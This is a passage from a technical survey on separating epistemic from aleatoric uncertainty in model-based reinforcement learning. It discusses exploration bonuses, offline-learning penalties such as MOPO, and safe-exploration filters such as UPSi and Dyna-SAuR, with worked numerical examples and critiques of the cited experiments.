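Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the information-gain bonus goes to zero as data accumulate. The posterior concentrates around the true dynamics, so another transition hardly changes it. Each state's value with the bonus then approaches its value for the task alone, whereas a bonus that never fades can permanently change which policy is best.

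They also show how fast the bonus shrinks for smooth dynamics and a suitable Gaussian process. The rate is

n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where n is the number of transitions, d the number of inputs and α a measure of smoothness. With α = 2, halving this rate takes 8 times as much data for two inputs and 64 times as much for eight. The formula applies to passively collected data, and choosing the data actively may do better.

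The proof assumes that the prior does not rule out the true dynamics and that enough data would identify them. It also assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere, but the choice between total uncertainty and information gain matters most when the variance is not constant, and the evidence for that case comes from experiments.

Caron and colleagues used two versions of Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car has to climb out of a valley. One version had constant noise, while the other had more noise at high speeds and near the valley floor. They first trained an ensemble on data from a random policy. Its information gain fell towards zero in both versions, while its prediction error and total entropy levelled off at higher values.

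They then trained a policy on rollouts of up to 100 steps from the ensemble, with either total entropy or information gain as the bonus. The table shows how many of 20 runs solved the task in fewer than 1,000 real steps. A random policy did not solve it even in 10,000.

| Bonus | Constant noise | State-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | 10 | 8 |
| Information gain | 17 | 18 |

The result for constant noise is surprising, because the two bonuses then differ only by a constant and should rank the states identically. Caron and colleagues suggest that estimation errors prevent this in practice. The constant may also matter, because an episode ends when the car gets out, and a fixed bonus at every step changes how much the policy gains by finishing early.

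Information gain was clearly a better bonus than total entropy in this test. It led by 7 runs with constant noise and 10 with state-dependent noise, but with only 20 runs per setting, the difference between those leads could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that total entropy does worse because the noise varies. It also leaves out the variance of the members' means, so it does not compare disagreement with information gain.

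Planning made a large difference. When Caron and colleagues gave the same bonuses to a method that learned without rollouts, it never solved the task in 1,000 steps. Such a method can reward only places it has already visited, whereas a dynamics model can estimate a place's information gain before the robot goes there. In simulated mazes, planning without a bonus did not help much either, and the combination did best. On a chain of 50 states, Gaussian processes explored only slightly better than an ensemble, so a rough posterior may be enough to choose where to explore.

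### Earlier exploration methods

According to Caron and colleagues, VIME (2016) was the first method to use information gain about a neural network's weights as an exploration bonus. It computed the bonus after each real transition and did not plan ahead. Model-Based Active Exploration (2019) and Plan2Explore (2020) used the idea in planning. Model-Based Active Exploration scores a state by how much the ensemble members' full predictive distributions differ. Plan2Explore works in a latent dynamics model and uses the variance of the members' mean predictions. Neither of these two methods came with a proof that the bonus fades.

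Optimistic active exploration (OPAX) followed in 2023 with a convergence result. It plans for the largest information gain under the most favourable dynamics the posterior allows. When the dynamics are modelled with a Gaussian process, the epistemic uncertainty provably goes to zero, assuming that the model's confidence intervals contain the true dynamics and that the kernel suits them. With an ensemble of neural networks, the intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true dynamics.

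A robot can also explore without a bonus by using Thompson sampling. It draws one model from the posterior and acts as if that model were true, so it tries any action that some plausible model favours. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) counts uncertainty estimates as good only if an agent learns faster this way than by acting on random draws of the noise.

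### Disagreement against information gain

A related problem gives some evidence on whether to divide epistemic uncertainty by the noise. Many programs store past transitions and choose which to train on again, usually those with the largest errors in predicted future reward. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* that this choice favours noisy transitions, much as the noisy TV attracts an explorer.

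One experiment compared ways of choosing which lever pulls to replay, using five levers that all paid 2 on average, with noise standard deviations from 0.1 to 2.1. Choosing by error replayed the noisiest lever too often. Favouring the levers with the fewest updates did better, and information gain did better still, coming close to an ideal rule that used the true distance between each estimate and the correct average. On 57 Atari games, with only three runs per game, information gain also gave a higher median score than choosing by error, even when both methods used the same kind of ensemble.

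Carrasco-Davis and colleagues report that epistemic uncertainty alone did not work well as a priority in practice because, they argue, its size does not show how easily new data will reduce it. This supports using information gain rather than disagreement when the goal is to learn quickly from each update. But they were choosing among stored transitions, which are equally easy to revisit wherever they were collected, whereas a robot may have to drive a long way to reach the tiles.

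Besides disagreement, their epistemic term includes the squared distance between the ensemble's average prediction and the recorded target, which catches errors that all members share. But the recorded target is one noisy outcome, so this distance also includes the noise. Dividing by the noise variance keeps noisy levers from dominating, but the score no longer goes to zero once the average is right.

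### Separate penalties for noise and ignorance

When the aim is to avoid risk rather than to learn, a designer may want to penalise both kinds of uncertainty, but not equally. Depeweg and colleagues do this for a policy that minimises a cost, using their Bayesian neural network with a random input:

1. Draw M sets of weights from the posterior.
2. Run N rollouts with each set, keeping the weights fixed and drawing new noise at every step.
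3. At each step, average the cost over the N rollouts of each set. The variance of these M averages is the epistemic risk.
4. Compute the variance of the cost among the N rollouts of each set. The average of these M variances is the aleatoric risk.

The policy then minimises

expected cost + sum over steps of √(a² × epistemic risk + b² × aleatoric risk)

where the designer chooses the weights a and b. Setting them equal gives the usual penalty on total uncertainty. If the cost were simply the predicted position, weights of 1 would give the noisy state A and the little-known state B the same penalty, 0.2005. With b = 0, the penalty would be 0.2 at B and only 0.014 at A.

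The estimate of epistemic risk includes some noise, because an average over N rollouts still varies with the noise. This adds 1/N of the aleatoric risk to the estimate. Depeweg and colleagues used 25 rollouts per set on one of their two test systems, which adds 4% of the aleatoric risk. At state A, that would be 0.0016, eight times the true epistemic variance. Subtracting the expected excess would remove the bias.

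The sum over steps also does not account for the way independent noise partly cancels over a rollout. If the standard deviation is 1 at each of 100 steps, the criterion gives 100 for both independent noise and a persistent model error, although the noise gives the total cost a standard deviation of only 10. Depeweg and colleagues chose the sum because low risk at every step guarantees low risk overall, and a designer can make b smaller than a to allow for the cancellation.

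They also link epistemic risk to model bias, which they define as the squared difference between the real and predicted average cost, summed over the steps. If the true system is like a random draw from the posterior, the expected bias equals the summed epistemic risk. Penalizing epistemic risk should therefore keep the policy where the model's predictions are accurate. The argument fails if the posterior is too narrow or if every model it allows shares an error.

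### An industrial plant and a wind turbine

Depeweg and colleagues tested the criterion on two simulators, each with a fixed set of transitions from an existing controller. The first, the industrial benchmark, imitates features of real industrial plants. The controller that generated its 30,000 transitions mostly kept two of the three settings between 40 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the model had little training data outside that range.

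A policy trained without any penalty had high model bias and a high real cost. In one example, its predicted and real costs diverged after about 20 steps of a 100-step run. With a = 4 and b = 0, the two stayed close and the real cost was lower. Across all settings, penalising epistemic risk alone gave the best trade-offs between bias and cost. Adding a penalty on noise, or replacing the epistemic risk with the distance to the nearest training data, made the results worse.

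The second simulator models a wind turbine, whose output depends heavily on unpredictable wind. The data contained only about 5,000 transitions, and the controller had hardly moved from its neutral action. The best trade-offs came from policies with a noise weight of b = 7.5. Depeweg and colleagues explain that turbulence strongly affects the average cost in the noisiest states.

This explanation seems incomplete, because the criterion already includes the expected cost, which would account for turbulence if the model predicted its effect correctly. A further penalty can improve the average result only if the model is wrong about the noisy states or the policy search does not find the best policy. With so few transitions, the network's noise estimate may have included some of the model's error, in which case the noise penalty would partly have penalized epistemic uncertainty.

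The two simulators show that no single pair of weights suits every system. A designer without a simulator would struggle to choose the weights, because comparing them requires running many policies on the real system.

### Learning from fixed data

The same problem arises in offline learning, where a program trains a policy entirely on recorded transitions and cannot collect more. If the policy finds actions whose results the model predicts too favourably, no new data will correct the model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, respond by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

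penalised reward = r − λu

where r is the predicted reward, u an upper bound on the model's error for that state and action, and λ a constant.

The gap between a policy's total reward in the model and its real total reward equals a discounted sum of differences, one for each step of a rollout. Each difference is the average future reward from the next states that the model predicts, minus the average from the next states that would really follow. If the penalty λu is at least as large as each difference, subtracting it from the model's reward at every step gives a lower bound on the policy's real total reward.

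The bound can require large penalties even for small errors. If rewards never exceed 1 in magnitude and each step counts for 99% as much as the one before, the general version gives λ = 99. An error of 0.01 in the predicted distribution then gives a penalty of 0.99, almost the maximum reward for a step. More importantly, nobody knows the true error. According to *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the MOPO paper gives no specific penalty that provably satisfies the condition. Outside the data, a valid penalty would have to be about as large as the highest possible total reward.

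*Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows how too much caution can keep a policy from reaching rewards. In its toy task, the data cover only a diagonal band through the middle of a square, and the rewards are in the upper right corner. A policy trained with MOPO stays away from the corner because uncertainty rises with distance from the band.

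Their remedy uses the same uncertainty estimate first as a bonus, then as a penalty. One policy earns the bonus and generates rollouts that reach further from the data. These rollouts help train a second, cautious policy under the penalty, and only this second policy runs on the real system. In the toy task, it reached the corner. On standard robot benchmarks, the method beat its cautious baselines by 30% overall, but the results were uneven. On one dataset of random hopper movements, it scored 9.2, compared with 31.7 for MOPO.

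### Why a noise estimate can work as a penalty

In practice, MOPO sets u to the largest variance that any ensemble member predicts. This variance is nominally aleatoric, so it looks like the wrong choice for a penalty on model error.

A penalty based on predicted variance can still work because the variance heads also capture model error. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the simulated robots in the usual benchmarks are deterministic. Any variance that the heads predict there is therefore model error. Using the largest predicted variance helps in unfamiliar states, where the heads extrapolate differently and one high output is enough to raise the penalty.

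The penalty is likely to fail when the system has real noise. With correct variance heads, it would be 0.04 at the well-known state A and 0.0002 at the little-known state B. The policy would therefore avoid A, which the model predicts well, and prefer B, where the model may be badly wrong. A cautious designer may want to avoid noise, but doing so does not help satisfy the condition in the proof.

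Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six penalties with the true prediction error in two tests. In the first, they trained a model on data from one policy and measured its errors on data from others. In the second, they trained policies inside the model with no penalty, picked the five whose rewards the model overestimated most, and replayed their imagined states and actions in the real simulator. The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the error for five of the six penalties.

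| Penalty | Cheetah, other data | Hopper, other data | Cheetah, exploited model | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two means | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Total standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the log density between members | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

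MOPO's penalty did nearly as well as the difference between means, and total uncertainty did slightly better than either. This makes sense in a noiseless simulator, where both parts of total uncertainty reflect model error. One part reflects errors that the members share, and the other reflects errors that differ between them. The last two penalties depend on the exact shape of each member's forecast, and Lu and colleagues think they do worse when those shapes are inaccurate.

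For the cheetah, even the best penalty was less reliable at detecting the model's errors once a policy had exploited the model, and an offline method most needs to find those errors. The successful penalties also tracked prediction error more closely than distance from the data, so they could be low in unfamiliar states that the model happened to predict well.

Lu and colleagues measured error under deterministic dynamics, so these results do not show that a designer can ignore the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in general. A fairer test would add state-dependent noise to the simulator and compare each penalty with the error in the predicted mean. If the argument about states A and B is right, MOPO's penalty and the total standard deviation should lose much of their correlation with that error, while the difference between means should lose less.

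## Safe exploration with separated uncertainties

A penalty for uncertainty makes a policy less likely to enter a dangerous state, but a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Safe exploration is stricter because the robot must stay within its safety constraints while it learns how the system behaves, so it needs a bound on where each action could lead. The bound must tighten as the robot learns, or the robot will never be able to do more than it could at the start.

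### The safe-exploration loop

The safe set contains the states and actions from which the robot can show, using its current model and uncertainty, that it will meet the constraints. Methods for enlarging the safe set mostly repeat these steps:

1. Bound the states that could follow a proposed action over the next several steps.
2. Allow the action only if every state within the bounds meets the constraints.
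3. Carry out an allowed action and record the transition.
4. Retrain the model, which reduces epistemic uncertainty where the new data are informative.
5. Recompute the bounds, and add the actions that now pass to the safe set.

Both kinds of uncertainty widen the bounds in step 1, but only the epistemic part can shrink in step 4. Once it is gone, noise alone sets the width of the bounds and the safe set stops growing.

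### A margin for the drifting vehicle

Suppose the drifting vehicle plans 25 moves in advance and a wall stands 10 units ahead. The controller accepts a plan only if the commanded final position is at least three standard deviations short of the wall. After n observed steps, this margin is

3 × √(25 × 0.01 + 25² × 0.01/(n + 1))

The first term under the root comes from the noise and the second from the remaining uncertainty about the drift. At the start the margin is 7.6 units, so the vehicle can aim at most 2.4 units ahead. After 99 observed steps the margin is 1.7 and the vehicle can aim 8.3 units ahead. No amount of data brings the margin below 1.5 units.

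The table compares this with two controllers that know the correct total uncertainty for one step but attribute all of it to one cause.

| How the controller treats the uncertainty | Margin at the start | After 99 steps | After unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits it correctly | 7.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Treats ignorance as noise | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Treats noise as ignorance | 10.6 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

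Treating ignorance as noise is dangerous early on. With a margin of 2.1, a plan that uses all the available space has a 20% chance of ending beyond the wall, although the controller is meant to limit that chance to 0.13%. The error almost disappears with more data, but the vehicle may crash before then.

Treating noise as ignorance makes the controller far too cautious. At the start, its margin is larger than the distance to the wall, so it rejects even a plan to stay put. Even with unlimited data, it can aim only 2.5 units ahead, because it still computes its margin as if the noise will push the vehicle the same way 25 times in a row. More data cannot expand the safe set beyond that point.

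Separating the two uncertainties matters less if the vehicle fully corrects its position after every step. The margin is then 0.42 at the start and 0.30 after unlimited data, however the controller divides the total uncertainty. The separation matters most for systems that can't correct themselves quickly, such as a walking robot with both feet off the ground.

### Gaussian-process methods

Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues presented an early version of the loop, with a proof, in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). They modelled the dynamics with a Gaussian process and used a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases as the system returns to a resting point. A state is in their safe region if this quantity would decrease for every dynamics function within the model's confidence intervals. Data from inside the region narrow the intervals,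 which lets the region grow. In simulation, their method improved a controller for an upright pendulum without letting the pendulum fall.

A Gaussian process suits this purpose because it models the two uncertainties separately, with a parameter for the noise variance and a formula for the uncertainty about the function. The guarantee still depends on a suitable kernel and noise level, and on a safe initial controller. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) lists this work among methods that rely on strong assumptions, such as stable dynamics or a prior safe controller.

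*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) adds a deliberate search for information. It is pessimistic about safety, accepting a policy only if it meets the constraint under all plausible dynamics. Among the acceptable policies, it optimistically prefers those that could reach the most uncertain states, much as OPAX does without constraints. Its proof of safety during learning requires calibrated confidence intervals, which a neural network may not provide. Eisele and colleagues count it among methods with soft constraints, which ensure safety only on average.

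### How UPSi checks an action

Gaussian processes become expensive with large datasets, which is one reason to want the same loop for neural networks. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, build one on a probabilistic ensemble. Their filter, UPSi, sits between a learning policy and the robot:

1. A controller that already keeps the system safe gathers the first data, and the ensemble trains on them.
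2. The policy proposes an action.
3. The filter looks for a sequence of actions that begins as close as possible to the proposal. For each step of the sequence it computes a reachable set, meant to contain every state the system could be in by then.
4. The sequence passes if all the reachable sets meet the constraints and stay where the model is reliable, and if the last one lies in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.
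5. The robot carries out the first action only, and the filter plans again from the new state.
6. After each episode, the ensemble trains on the enlarged dataset. The terminal set grows to include states along the plans that passed.

Frauenknecht and colleagues define the certain set, the region where the model is reliable, using the gain from Infoprop, v/(v + s²). Here v is the estimated noise variance and s² is the variance of the model error. The gain falls from near 1 to near 0 as the members' disagreement grows relative to the noise. It is 0.995 at the noisy, well-known state A and 0.005 at the quiet, little-known state B. A state and action are in the certain set if the gain, averaged over the state variables, reaches a threshold. The experiments used a threshold of 0.9 for a pendulum and a drone and 0.7 for a cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole.

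The averaging can hide high epistemic uncertainty about a single variable. The drone has 12 state variables, so if the gain is 0 for one and 1 for the rest, the average is 0.92 and the filter still treats the model as certain. This could be dangerous if the uncertain variable were the tilt that the constraints limit. Requiring every constrained variable to pass the threshold separately would avoid the problem.

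### Noise in the bound, ignorance at the gate

UPSi uses epistemic uncertainty only to decide whether the filter may use the model. Once the state and action are in the certain set, the width of the reachable sets depends on aleatoric uncertainty alone.

For the drifting vehicle, the gain after n observed steps is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 0.9 after 8 steps. A filter with that threshold would then ignore the remaining uncertainty about the drift. Over 25 steps, however, that uncertainty contributes more variance than the noise, so a margin of three standard deviations should be 2.9 units, compared with 1.5 for noise alone. The experiments used shorter plans of 9 to 15 steps, for which the omission matters less.

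UPSi comes in two versions that handle noise differently. The version with proofs assumes that the noise at each step has a hard limit, and its reachable sets allow for the worst case at every step. If the limit is three standard deviations, or 0.3 units for the vehicle, the set extends 25 × 0.3 = 7.5 units after 25 steps. This is the same margin as for the controller that treats noise as epistemic uncertainty, and more data cannot reduce it. To keep the sets small, the theory adds a feedback controller that pulls the system back towards the planned path. With full correction at every step, the vehicle's set would extend only 0.3 units.

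The simplified version, which Frauenknecht and colleagues used in their learning experiments, adds the variances instead and has no feedback controller. Its margin after 25 steps is 1.5. Once the vehicle has passed the gate at 8 observed steps, a plan with that margin has about a 6% chance of ending beyond the wall. In this example, only the proven version's margin is wide enough to cover the ignored drift error.

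### What the proofs assume

UPSi has two main theorems. One states that the reachable sets contain every state the real system could reach under the planned actions. It requires the following:

- Within the certain set, no member predicts less noise than there really is.
- Within the certain set, the ensemble's predictions have no bias.
- The dynamics and the noise change smoothly, at rates with known limits.

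By the other theorem, if the filter finds an acceptable plan at the start, it will always find one, so the system never violates a constraint. Besides the conditions above, the theorem requires a safe initial controller and a model that only improves, so that noise estimates fall towards the true values without going below them and the certain set never loses a member. It also requires that the terminal controller keep the reachable sets from growing too large, and that replanning from a new state never produce wider sets than the old plan did. The proof of this theorem is in supplementary material that the journal may not have sent to reviewers.

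The conditions on noise and bias come from Infoprop and amount to assuming that the ensemble has already separated the two uncertainties correctly. Frauenknecht and colleagues cite the Infoprop paper's tests of these conditions and give a further reason for each. They argue that initialising the variance heads suitably can ensure that the noise estimate is never too low. Starting with a high estimate should help, because it then approaches the true noise level from above, but training can push it below that level if the ensemble members memorise their data.

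They argue that bias is typically negligible if the networks have enough capacity. But even with enough capacity, ensemble members can share an error because of early stopping or regularisation. The networks in the learning experiments were also small, with two hidden layers of 16 units each, even for the drone.

They defend the assumption of steady improvement by noting that it is common in methods that learn episode by episode, but common use doesn't show that the assumption is true. Disagreement among five ensemble members is so imprecise that some states could drop out of the certain set by chance each time the ensemble is retrained.

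The gate cannot detect a failure of these assumptions, because it relies on the same estimates. In the earlier ensemble, every member makes the same error of 0.3, and the noise variance is 0.01. The variance heads output 0.10 and the members agree perfectly, so the gain is 1. If the error keeps the same direction for 25 steps, the system ends 7.5 units from the predicted path, outside the simplified reachable set, which extends 4.7 units. The proven version would extend 24 units and contain the error, but a set that wide would rule out most useful plans.

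### Experiments with UPSi

Frauenknecht and colleagues tested the proven reachable sets on a simulated cart-pole whose noise and smoothness limits they knew. They trained the ensemble on 30,000 rollouts and ran the simulator 100,000 times with the same planned actions and feedback. The simulator's trajectories stayed inside the predicted sets. This supports the theorem when its conditions are met by design, but it does not show that an ensemble early in training would meet them.

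They then used the simplified version during learning on the pendulum, the cart-pole and the drone, with eight runs per task. They compared it with XMPSC, an earlier filter that also uses a probabilistic ensemble but does not require the model to be certain. UPSi led to fewer constraint violations, especially on the cart-pole and the drone, and policies trained with it earned about as much reward as those trained without a filter.

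The paper plots the violations over time without giving totals, but it does give the total number of steps at which each filter failed to find an acceptable plan. Such a step is not a violation, since the filter can continue with its previous plan. The table also shows how often each filter changed the policy's action in evaluation, as a range across runs.

| | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
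| UPSi, steps without a plan | 11 (0.04%) | 382 (0.75%) | 430 (0.42%) |
| XMPSC, steps without a plan | 142 (0.56%) | 3,660 (7.15%) | 664 (0.65%) |
| UPSi, actions changed | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| XMPSC, actions changed | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |

UPSi intervened more often than XMPSC but failed to find a plan less often. The researchers think XMPSC did worse because nothing prevents its planner from exploiting errors in the model. This is plausible, but the two filters also differ in how they predict reachable sets and solve the planning problem. Running UPSi with and without its certain set would isolate the effect of the gate.

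None of UPSi's formal guarantees applied during these learning runs. Besides adding variances and leaving out feedback, the simplified filter checked certainty only along the centre of each reachable set and treated the constraints as heavy penalties. If it had used up its previous plan and found no new one, it passed the policy's action through unchanged. Solving one planning problem took 0.04 to 0.1 seconds on the pendulum but 10 to 26 seconds on the drone, far too long for a real flight.

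### A learned filter

UPSi solves a planning problem before every action. Dyna-SAuR, the method of Eisele and colleagues, moves most of this work into training by learning the filter itself. Each iteration has three stages:

1. An ensemble of seven networks trains on all the data so far.
2. A filter trains entirely inside the model. It earns a reward of 1 for every step in which the state is safe and the model is certain. Leaving either region ends the rollout with a penalty of 100.
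3. A control policy trains through the filter, both in the model and on the real system. Its 40,000 real transitions go into the next iteration's data.

Because the filter treats entering an uncertain region as a failure, it learns to change course before the model becomes unreliable. It must also avoid states that are still safe but lead inevitably to failure. For example, a walking robot that has jumped too hard will exceed a height limit whatever it does in the air, so the filter has to intervene before the jump.

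The filter divides the action space with a flat boundary and moves any action on the excluded side to the nearest allowed one. A single vector defines the boundary. Its direction determines which actions to keep, and its length determines how many to exclude, from almost none at length 0 to almost all at length 1. A small penalty on the length discourages unnecessary exclusions.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR in ten runs each on a cart-pole that had to reach a goal near the end of its track and on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state variables. Dyna-SAuR had at least two orders of magnitude fewer failures than any of the three methods they compared it with, and no cart-pole run had more than one failure. Among the safety methods, it earned the most reward on the cart-pole and about as much as the best on Walker. Infoprop without a filter earned more on both tasks, so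 the added safety reduced reward.

The researchers counted failures only after giving the method its initial data, which they gathered without safety constraints. The cart-pole needed 30,000 initial transitions and Walker needed 4 million, which is 100 times as many as one iteration collects. The other methods had an equally long uncounted start, so the comparison is fair, but it does not show that a real robot could learn to walk from nothing with so few falls. If a robot has existing logs, they could provide the initial data.

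Dyna-SAuR's certain set uses Infoprop's information loss, which is the same at states A and B, so it could admit a low-noise state about which the ensemble members disagree widely. Eisele and colleagues checked for such errors on the cart-pole by comparing the first five models of one run with the simulator over two grids of states. Every state and action they tested in the certain set had a one-step prediction error below 0.01, and the accurate region was considerably larger than the certain set. The variance heads' tendency to overestimate noise in unfamiliar states may have helped.

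This is direct evidence that the gate was conservative on one simple system. The researchers report no comparable check for Walker, where the certain set also grew less. They also didn't test the filter without the certainty requirement, so we can't tell how much of the reduction in failures came from that requirement.

Dyna-SAuR does not prove that the real system stays safe. One of its proofs shows that each vector corresponds to exactly one cut of the action space. Another derives a lower bound on the average time to failure from the filter's expected reward. For example, an expected reward of 90 out of a possible 100 implies an average of at least 298 steps before failure. But this bound is for failure in the model, and it applies to the real system only if the model is accurate throughout the certain set.

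### Different responses to noise and mismatch

These filters use the split to decide which actions to allow, but a robot can also use it to decide how to respond when something goes wrong. *TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated robot arm that lifts a cube, without changing the arm's trained policy.

Their "aleatoric" uncertainty is sensor noise, which corrupts the robot's reading of the state but does not affect the next state. They detect it by measuring how far an observation is from those seen in normal operation. Their "epistemic" uncertainty is a mismatch between the learned dynamics and the real ones, such as a cube that is heavier than usual. They detect it by comparing an ensemble's average prediction with what happened. Unlike disagreement among the ensemble's members, this comparison can reveal an error they all share, but only after the robot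 has acted, so it cannot show in advance that an action is safe.

The system averages five new readings when the sensor alarm goes off and reduces the size of the action by 30% when the mismatch alarm goes off. The table shows the percentage of successful lifts in 1,000 attempts per condition.

| Response | Normal | Sensor noise | Double mass | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 63.8 | 72.4 | 44.6 |
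| Always average readings | 97.4 | 89.2 | 64.8 | 57.3 |
| Always reduce actions | 88.6 | 58.4 | 78.3 | 50.2 |
| Both responses to either alarm | 96.8 | 80.6 | 70.1 | 59.4 |
| Separate response to each alarm | 99.6 | 94.2 | 84.2 | 80.4 |

The wrong response can be worse than none. With sensor noise, reducing every action lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 58.4%. With the heavier cube, using both responses whenever either alarm went off did slightly worse than doing nothing. Giving each alarm its own response did best in every condition with a disturbance.

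Some of this gain may come from reducing actions less often. With both disturbances present, the sensor alarm was on in 85% of steps and the mismatch alarm in only 14%. A controller that gives both responses to either alarm therefore reduces the arm's actions most of the time. Reducing actions in a random 14% of steps would test how much the timing matters.

The sensor response is also unrealistic because the simulator produces the five new readings from the true physical state. Kumar and colleagues did this to study the alarms separately from the quality of the noise removal, and they suggest that a real robot could use a standard filter instead. They also report a correlation of only 0.048 between the two uncertainty scores, but they measured it on videos of people, not on the robot arm.

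Sensor faults also matter for safety filters, because UPSi and Dyna-SAuR both take the robot's current state as known. *Towards Safe World Models* gives the example of a robot whose internal state no longer includes a hidden obstacle, so its model predicts a clear path. A tight bound around that prediction would not protect the robot from hitting the obstacle.

### Places the robot may not visit

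The loop enlarges the safe set only if data collected inside the set help predict the dynamics outside it. The vehicle can measure its drift on any safe step, but the robot in the yard can't learn about the ramp's coating without driving onto the ramp. If the safety rule forbids that until the robot knows the coating, it will never be able to learn about it.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose the track continues onto another surface, where the drift has the same prior as before and a correlation of ρ with the drift on the familiar surface. Even after unlimited data from the familiar side, the variance of the drift on the other side is still

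0.01 × (1 − ρ²)

If the space there has room for a 25-step margin of 3 units, the vehicle can cross only when the correlation ρ is at least 0.94. At ρ = 0.95, the margin falls to 2.8 units and the safe set expands, but at ρ = 0.5 the margin stays at or above 6.7 units, however long the vehicle operates on its own side.

In a Gaussian process, the kernel specifies this correlation explicitly, so an engineer can question it. A neural network's assumptions about new places are implicit in its architecture and training. The ensemble members may make similar predictions beyond the boundary because they extrapolate in the same way, even though no data support those predictions. A filter would then let the robot cross the boundary too early.

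The certain set also limits how much the robot can learn from each step. For one state variable with normal noise and normal uncertainty about the mean, the expected information gain is −½ ln(gain). UPSi's threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes any action expected to provide more than 0.053 nats. The vehicle's first step provides 0.35 nats. Because the gate rules out the most informative actions, the robot has to learn in small steps near the edge of the certain set. Neither UPSi nor Dyna-SAuR directs exploration toward that edge, though Eisele and colleagues suggest active exploration as a next step, particularly for systems with many state variables.

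A robot can sometimes get the missing information without taking the full risk. It might observe the ramp with a camera, use data from another robot or make a very short trial from which it can certainly retreat. Before the vehicle has any data, its margin is 0.42 units for a single step, compared with 7.6 for 25 steps. But a short trial works only if the vehicle can stop and reverse on the new surface, and it may not know whether it can. An engineer could also supervise a trial behind a physical barrier, so that a failure does no harm.

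Without outside information, the loop can correct overconfidence but not excessive caution. A robot that is too confident about a place goes there and discovers the error, perhaps by crashing, while one that is too cautious stays away and never collects the data that would show the place was safe.
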